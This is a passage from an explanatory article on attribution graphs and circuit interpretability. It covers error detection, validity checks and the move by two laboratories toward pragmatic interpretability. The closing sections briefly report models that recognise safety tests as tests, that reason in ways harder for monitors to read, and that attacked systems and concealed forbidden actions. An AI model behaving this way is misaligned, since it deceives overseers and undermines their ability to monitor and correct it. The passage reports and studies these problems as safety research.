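| Boolean | 0.2% | 58.81 | 75.87 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.45 | 92.47 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 62.55 | 70.17 |

CRV did best on every task. Its strongest competitors were at a disadvantage because they used only the model's outputs and weren't trained, while CRV learned from labelled steps of the same kind. But training alone doesn't explain the gap, since two classifiers that Zhao and colleagues trained on the model's activations scored only 53 to 56.

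### What the scores mean when errors are rare

AUROC doesn't account for how common errors are. On the Boolean task, only one step in 500 is wrong, so a classifier that labeled every step correct would be 99.8% accurate but find no errors. A classifier that catches most errors can also flag hundreds of correct steps for every real error.

Zhao and colleagues also report that CRV, when set to catch 95% of the errors, flags 79.17% of correct steps on the Boolean task, 37.09% on arithmetic and 79.61% on GSM8K. The next table applies these rates to 100,000 steps of each kind.

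| Task | Wrong steps | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps flagged | Share of flagged steps that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 200 | 190 | about 79,000 | 0.24% |
| Arithmetic | 1,200 | 1,140 | about 36,600 | 3.0% |
| GSM8K | 6,600 | 6,270 | about 74,400 | 7.8% |

On the Boolean task, a person would have to check about 417 flagged steps to find one error, compared with about 500 steps chosen at random. The AUROC of 75.87 is evidence that the graphs contain information about errors, but at this setting flagging saves very little work.

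A stricter setting would raise fewer false alarms and miss more errors. The AUPR summarises this trade-off by averaging, over all settings, the share of flagged steps that are wrong. For guessing, it roughly equals the share of all steps that are wrong. CRV's AUPR was 0.97% on the Boolean task, 28.92% on arithmetic and 14.3% on GSM8K, while the best of the other methods reached 0.38%, 5.59% and 10.80%. The improvement on arithmetic is large enough to be useful. On the Boolean task, about 99 in 100 warnings would be false even with CRV.

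The Boolean result also depends on very few errors. Zhao and colleagues tested on a fifth of the 126,624 steps, which would include only about 50 wrong ones. With so few errors, the AUROC could easily be off by several points, though probably not by the 17 points that separate CRV from the next best method.

### Errors look different in different tasks

A classifier trained on one task often failed on another. The next table gives the AUROC for each combination.

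| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |
| Best other method | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |

The classifier transferred somewhat between Boolean and arithmetic expressions, which have a similar form. It did worse than guessing when trained on Boolean expressions and tested on word problems, and also the other way round. Training on all three tasks worked fairly well on each, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error, but it needs labelled examples of each kind.

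Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways inside the model. The classifier may also have learned task-specific signs of difficulty, such as the length of an expression. Either way, a developer couldn't train the classifier on arithmetic and rely on it for other kinds of reasoning.

### Which measurements carry the signal

CRV's measurements fall into three groups, and some of them don't describe the graph's structure. Zhao and colleagues removed one group at a time and retrained the arithmetic classifier to find out which groups mattered.

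| Group removed | Examples | AUROC | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.47 | 37.09% |
| Overall statistics | Number of vertices, probability of the most likely next token, spread of the output probabilities | 89.62 | 44.54% |
| Vertex statistics | Strength of activations, influence on the output, active features in each layer | 88.31 | 49.07% |
| Shape | Density, degree, betweenness, path lengths | 90.89 | 39.19% |

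The vertex statistics, which describe which features are active and how strongly, were the most important group of measurements. The measurements of shape mattered least. Without any of the shape measurements, the classifier still scored 14 points higher than the best other method, so most of its advantage doesn't depend on how the vertices are connected. This weakens the claim that errors have a "structural fingerprint". The output probabilities alone scored only about 60 to 62 on arithmetic, so they aren't the main source of the advantage either.

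The groups also overlap, so removing one group doesn't show how well it would work alone. For example, density clearly differed between right and wrong steps on GSM8K, but it depends on the number of vertices, which belongs to another group.

Some measurements may also reflect the problem more than the reasoning. On GSM8K, the total number of active features was one of the most predictive measurements. The transcoders keep up to 128 features per token in each layer, so this total probably depends mostly on how much text the model has processed. On arithmetic, Zhao and colleagues tested expressions with five, seven and ten operators separately. CRV kept its lead at each length, so it wasn't just separating long expressions from short ones.

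They also built graphs at the last token of the step before the one they were judging. On GSM8K, these graphs predicted errors as well as the later ones did, with an AUROC of 70.32. On arithmetic, they reached 85.95, lower than the later graphs' 92.47 but higher than every other method. Part of the signal is therefore present before the model writes the faulty step. It could show that the model is about to make an error, or just that the next step is difficult.

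When Zhao and colleagues plotted the measurements in two dimensions, the wrong steps lay inside the region occupied by correct ones, but many correct steps lay where there were no wrong ones. This suggests that the graphs might be more useful for identifying steps that are safe to accept than for finding errors.

### Correcting two mistakes

Zhao and colleagues used the graphs to correct the model's arithmetic in two cases. In the first, the model was working out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding 7 first. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7, then reached the correct answer, 147.

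In the second case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It correctly reached 41, but treated the minus sign as a subtraction from −1 and answered −42. When Zhao and colleagues strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 to get −41.

The two corrections are evidence that these features influenced the model's choice of operation. They don't show that a graph's density or betweenness causes errors, because Zhao and colleagues changed one feature's activation, not the graph's shape. Two chosen examples also can't show how often such corrections would work, or how often the same change would make a correct answer wrong.

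Zhao and colleagues say that CRV takes too much computation for routine use. It requires a trained transcoder for every MLP layer and an attribution graph for every reasoning step, so it uses orders of magnitude more computation than methods that read the outputs or activations directly. They present CRV as a tool for studying errors. They tested only one model, so it is unknown whether larger models or mixtures of experts show the same patterns.

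### Wrong answers from retrieved documents

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to questions that a model answers using retrieved documents. They built attribution graphs for 500 correct and 500 wrong answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct on each of three datasets. The graphs of correct answers had longer paths, higher density and a higher average degree. They also depended less on a single hub, as measured by PageRank, which gives a vertex a high score if other high-scoring vertices point to it.

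A classifier trained on these graphs was on average 11.53% more accurate at judging the model's answers than the model itself was when asked whether its answer was right. But the classifier also received the edge weights and the type of each vertex, such as question or document, so this result doesn't show how much the graph's shape contributed. Half the answers in the test set were deliberately chosen to be wrong ones, and where errors are less common, a larger share of the errors the classifier flags would be false alarms.

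Guo and colleagues also noticed that when the model answered correctly, more of the influence in the early layers ran between the words of the question. They strengthened attention between those words, weakened early attention to the documents, and strengthened the link between question and answer in later layers. Accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, which is about 34 more correct answers. They compared the modified model only with the unmodified one, so it isn't clear whether all three changes were needed.

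*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports differences in average path length and similar graph measurements between 50 correct and 100 invented answers about images. These are differences between group averages, so they don't show whether anyone could recognise a single invented answer from its graph.

Ordinary benchmark failures are harder to analyse. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes in mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent tasks, with prompts averaging more than 12,000 tokens. They traced why a model preferred a wrong token to one that would have corrected its response. Only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, had a pair of tokens that met their criteria, and the attributions were informative for only some of these.

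## Whether a graph explains the model's behaviour

A graph can help predict an arithmetic error without explaining it, just as a falling barometer helps predict rain without causing it. To claim that a graph explains a behaviour, a researcher has to argue from the graph back to the network. The argument has four premises:

1. The edges track causes, so changing a source vertex in the original network affects the target roughly as the graph predicts.
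2. Training produced the structure, so the same method wouldn't find it in an untrained network.
3. No rival graph explains the behaviour equally well.
4. The graph holds on inputs that nobody has tested.

Any of these four premises can be true while another is false. In the small two-neuron network, the attributions of the second-layer edges exactly match the effects of ablating those edges, but they would also match if the weights were random. More modest claims depend on fewer premises. The claim that a feature raised the probability of an answer depends only on the edges being accurate, while the claim that a graph shows how the model adds numbers depends on all four.

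### Whether the edges track causes

The edges of an attribution graph are exact for the local replacement model, but that model matches the original only because it includes error vertices and uses fixed attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. For example, the line 2x − 1 approximates x² near x = 1. At x = 1.1 the line gives 1.2 and the function gives 1.21, but at x = 2 they give 3 and 4. Similarly, a graph may predict the effects of small changes well but large ones badly.

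To test whether a graph explains the model's behaviour, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model. In one test, they measured how changing one feature affected others and compared these effects with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, so larger predicted effects usually went with larger measured effects, but with many exceptions. A rank correlation compares only the order of the effects, so it doesn't show whether the graph predicted their sizes correctly.

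Another test compared how a change spreads through the original model and through the replacement. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. At that similarity, if the real effect has a length of 1, a part of length 0.6 lies at right angles to the predicted direction, and the replacement didn't predict that part. The errors compound over later layers, so a direct edge is more trustworthy than a long chain of edges.

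Ameisen and colleagues report that the experiments are generally consistent with their graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour. This is further support for the graphs, because edges unrelated to causes would not help in choosing features to steer with.

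These tests can show that an edge is wrong, but they are much worse at finding causes the graph omits, such as those hidden in attention patterns or error vertices. So a graph could pass every test and still leave out the step that decided the answer.

### When other components take over

The obvious way to check an edge is to ablate it, but the network can compensate for the loss. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites this compensation, known as self-repair or the hydra effect, as one reason that removing a component may not change the behaviour it normally produces.

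A network with one main component p and one backup b is enough to show the problem. Let p copy the input x, let b = ReLU(x − p), and let the output be y = p + b. The backup stays off as long as p does its job. With x = 1:

| Run | p | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| p set to 0, b held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attribution graph attributes the output y entirely to p, because the edge from p to y carries 1 and b is inactive. Ablating p leaves y unchanged, because b then produces it instead. Both results are correct, since p produced the output in the normal run but wasn't necessary for it.

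This differs from the OR gate in the section on circuit searches, where both inputs are active from the start. Here the backup becomes active only after the ablation, so a graph of the normal run doesn't contain it. Language models have such backups too. *Interpretability in the Wild* describes backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over copying the name in indirect object identification when researchers ablate the heads that normally do it.

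A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence against an edge. Researchers can hold the later components fixed, as in the last row of the table, to measure the direct effect alone. However, this puts the network in a state it would never reach by itself, since the backup should be on when x = 1 and p = 0. The direct effect is the right measurement for finding out how the model produced an answer. Someone who wants to stop a model from behaving dangerously needs the total effect, because removing p alone would achieve nothing.

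### Whether an untrained network would give the same result

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent activity in its brain. They had deliberately used a standard analysis that tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand tests produce about 50 positive results even when there is no real effect.

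*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The random network processed 300 sentences from film reviews. An uncorrected analysis found activations that correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, predicted this better than chance. The paper also lists earlier reports of the same problem, in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in random transformers and circuit discovery produced explanations of random networks.

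The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first specifies which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

over the questions q, where D measures how far apart two answers are. For an ordinary circuit search, the allowed explanations are subgraphs, the question is what the network outputs when everything outside the subgraph is ablated, and D could be the KL divergence. Written this way, a graph can go wrong in four distinct ways:

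- The estimate is noisy, so another sample of prompts gives another graph.
- Even the best allowed graph fits badly, for instance because the transcoder misses much of the computation.
- Several incompatible graphs fit equally well.
- The measurement concerns something other than the claim, for example when someone cites strong connections within a cluster as proof that its neurons share a function.

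More data helps with the first problem but not with the other three.

To check a result against untrained networks, the paper proposes a test similar to the shuffled-weight comparisons used for clusters. The researcher randomises the network B times, applies the same method to each random copy, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If two of 100 random copies match the real network's score, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. Twenty copies are enough to reach a p of 0.048 if none of them matches that score.

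The paper applied this test to probes on three tasks, using 100 randomised networks for each. On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. On parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. The last task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from activations in the small language model Pythia-160m. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones.

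However, a random network scrambles the words it receives without erasing them, so a probe can still learn which pattern belongs to which word. The paper makes this point about parts of speech, where much of the information is already in the embeddings. If a probe does equally well on a trained network and a random one, then the trained network's later layers added nothing the probe could detect, but the information may still be there.

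A circuit that reproduces the output of a random network describes that network correctly, but it doesn't show that the network learned an algorithm. Accurate edges don't show this either, because an attribution rule can predict the effects of interventions whether or not training has given the weights any useful structure. The paper suggests using the correlation between attributions and measured effects as the score in its test. The correlation of 0.72 for attribution graphs would then need to be compared with the correlation for randomised networks to determine how much of it reflects learned structure.

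The paper argues that such checks needn't take much computation, because researchers can randomise one block of the network, rotate the activations at one layer, or shuffle the labels. These checks work well for probes, which take little computation to retrain. But an attribution graph depends on a transcoder trained for one particular network. That transcoder would probably fit an altered network badly, which would make the comparison unfair. Training a new transcoder for each randomised copy would repeat the most computationally intensive part of the method. Using per-layer transcoders or graphs of plain neurons would make the test much more practical.

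### Whether a rival explanation fits equally well

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations of networks small enough that they could check every candidate. One was an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. In it they found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly, and 25 ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations exactly.

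They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for each. One algorithm computes "A or B" and "not both", then checks that both are true. The other computes "A only" and "B only", then checks that at least one is true.

| A | B | A or B | Not both | A only | B only | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
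| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs always agree, but the intermediate steps differ. "A or B" and "not both" each take different values on the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), while "A only" and "B only" are 0 on both inputs.

To test whether the network implements an algorithm, Méloux and colleagues used interchange interventions. They set an intermediate variable in the algorithm to the value it would have on another input, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly. In total, they found 159 perfect ways to match algorithm steps to groups of neurons. A researcher who had tested only one of the algorithms would have had excellent evidence for it and no reason to suspect that the other also fitted.

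Some of this variety may be harmless. Two circuits might differ only by a neuron that does nothing useful, and requiring the smallest possible circuits would remove such duplicates. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many incompatible circuits remained even after Méloux and colleagues selected for small size. The implications for language models are less clear. XOR has only four possible inputs, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. A language model's behaviour constrains an explanation much more, but the model also contains vastly more possible subgraphs.

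Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss another reply, that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Engineers could use any graph that correctly predicts what the model will do and shows how to change it. This is reasonable as long as the rival graphs lead to the same interventions. When they lead to different ones, at least one graph is wrong about something that matters, and the researcher needs a further experiment to find out which.

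*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a case where such an experiment settles the matter, an OR gate whose inputs A and B both copy the network's input X. As in the earlier OR gate, either vertex is enough by itself, so choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. But suppose X is 0 and the researcher sets one vertex to 1:

| Change, with X = 0 | Network | Circuit A | Circuit B | Both |
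|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both vertices predicts the network's output in each case. Testing more kinds of intervention is a sound strategy because each new test can only reduce the number of graphs that predict every result correctly. This is easy here because the two pathways are known in advance. In a large network, where a backup pathway may work only in some contexts, researchers don't know which intervention would distinguish the competing graphs. If several graphs pass every available test, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

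Even if a network implements one true algorithm, researchers need this kind of evidence to justify a claim about which algorithm it is.

### Whether the graph holds on new inputs

Even a unique and accurate graph may apply only to the inputs used to find it. Proving that a circuit works on every input is much harder than checking it on one, so researchers have to rely on samples of inputs. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) tested how far a circuit carries over from one kind of input to another.

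Sun studied addition in Gemma-2-2b, a language model with about 79,000 edges between its attention heads and MLPs. The problems fell into 64 groups according to the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each group, Sun gave every edge e a score,

c(e) = average of L(model without e) − L(model)

where L measures how well the model does on the task. This avoids having to decide which edges are in the circuit and which are out. Sun then ranked the edges in each group and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of groups. A model counts as stable on a task if these correlations are high on average, even for the least favourable of the chosen ways to divide the task.

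With a cut-off of 0.6 for the correlation, the 64 groups formed roughly five families:

- both numbers have the same number of digits
- their lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

A model that had fully learned that a + b = b + a could treat a two-digit number plus a five-digit number just like the reverse. Gemma's circuits for the two orders were different, and on 1,000 problems per group, it was more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20%. Its accuracy also dropped steeply between adding two six-digit numbers and adding a six-digit number to a seven-digit one, which belong to different families. Within a family, accuracy fell more smoothly as the numbers got longer.

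The attribution graph for 36 + 59 in an earlier section covers only one pair of two-digit numbers. It comes from a different model than Gemma, but Gemma's results are still a reason not to assume that it would also describe how a model adds an eight-digit number to a two-digit one.

But the number of families depends on the cut-off. At 0.4 all 64 groups form a single family, and as the cut-off approaches 1 each group becomes its own family. Sun checked the division with a two-dimensional map of the circuits that doesn't use a cut-off, and the five families were still separate. The single family at 0.4 suggests that some components are important for all addition, so a graph from one group may be partly correct for the others.

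Another weakness of the rank correlation is that it counts all 79,000 edges equally. Most of them probably matter very little, so noise in their order could make two similar circuits look different. Sun's top 200 components for each group do overlap heavily within a family, which is some reassurance. Each edge was also tested separately, so backups could have gone unnoticed.

Sun describes the link between unstable circuits and poor accuracy as potentially causal, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Long second numbers could be difficult for some other reason that affects both the circuit and the accuracy. Even if the link isn't causal, it can be useful, because developers could treat a change in the circuit between two kinds of input as a warning that good results on one kind won't carry over to the other. Sun found a similar relationship for Boolean expressions and for questions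 about sports, and reports that asking a model to reason in written steps can make its circuits more stable.

### Using a partial graph to choose an experiment

A graph that doesn't fully satisfy any of these premises can still be useful if researchers treat it as a source of hypotheses. Their evidence then comes from an experiment on the original network, and the graph only has to help them choose a good experiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts this kind of exploratory work from its statistical requirements.

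In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), for example, Goel and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a sentence saying that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They wanted to know how this sentence led the model to choose the wrong letter.

Researchers examined which pairs of features determined where attention heads attend, which is only a small part of a complete graph. Features that detect harm on one token combined with refusal features on another to reduce attention to the correct answer. This suggested that suppressing the refusal features would restore the correct answers, and suppressing just one of them raised the number of correct answers from about 62 to about 120, an accuracy of 93%.

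The experiment did not require first showing that this part of the graph was complete or unique. It also recovered most of the lost accuracy, which is far more convincing than a small change in the predicted direction. The result is better evidence that the refusal feature matters than that it acts through attention, because the feature could influence an answer in several ways. The findings cover one model and one narrow behaviour, and Goel and colleagues call them preliminary.

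Researchers working this way find the mechanisms they think to look for, but a successful intervention doesn't rule out others. It can support the conclusion that a feature causes much of a problem, but not that researchers have found every cause, which a safety guarantee would require.

### Two laboratories change course

The teams that developed many of these methods have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025) that their team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for what they call pragmatic interpretability. One of them was Arthur Conmy, whose work on ACDC automated the search for circuits.

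Nanda had signalled the change earlier, in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Wiblin. By then, Nanda no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models fully, and hoped instead to identify perhaps 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time and fill the gaps with other safety techniques.

The team's new approach has three main principles: to work directly on problems that stand in the way of a good outcome from artificial general intelligence, to choose problems where its skills give it an advantage, and to measure progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task is a concrete test that stands in for the real goal, such as finding out what a model is hiding when researchers already know the answer. The post also recommends "method minimalism", or trying simple techniques such as prompting, steering and probes first and designing something more complicated only if they fail. Under this rule, training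 a transcoder is worthwhile only if an attribution graph does better than a probe.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an important influence. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. They investigated this by steering its activations away from that recognition, a simple technique that requires no graph.

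One reader of the post objected that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the effects of their theories, least of all before developing them. If a full account of neural networks would be a breakthrough of this kind, proxy tasks could steer researchers away from it. The DeepMind team allows for some curiosity-driven exploration, but recommends setting a time limit and ending with a proxy task to check whether the exploration found anything real.

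Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main goal had been to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. That work produced attribution graphs, which Lindsey helped develop. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

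Several of Lindsey's reasons concern how the models have changed. They increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their text may no longer reveal what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to investigate why.

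Another reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into ordinary text has gone better. Anthropic has trained Claude to do this translation with a technique called natural language autoencoders. The company now uses monitors based on tools of this kind in production, although Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. As with a graph, a text description could be plausible but wrong, and a different one might fit the same activations.

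The two changes are evidence that complete graphs have been slow to produce useful results, especially because the people who made the changes had good reason to want the graphs to succeed. They are weaker evidence that such graphs are impossible, since a laboratory under time pressure may abandon a sound programme that takes too long. In the October 2026 essay discussed earlier, however, Cammarata argues that the outlook for mechanistic interpretability may be far better than researchers had feared, because they can study a network's own neurons without first training a second model to untangle them.

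Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic's fellowship programme, combine Cammarata's interest in neurons with the laboratories' preference for practical tests. They used individual neurons without building a graph of the whole network. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model, and helped show that most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested for making models forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.
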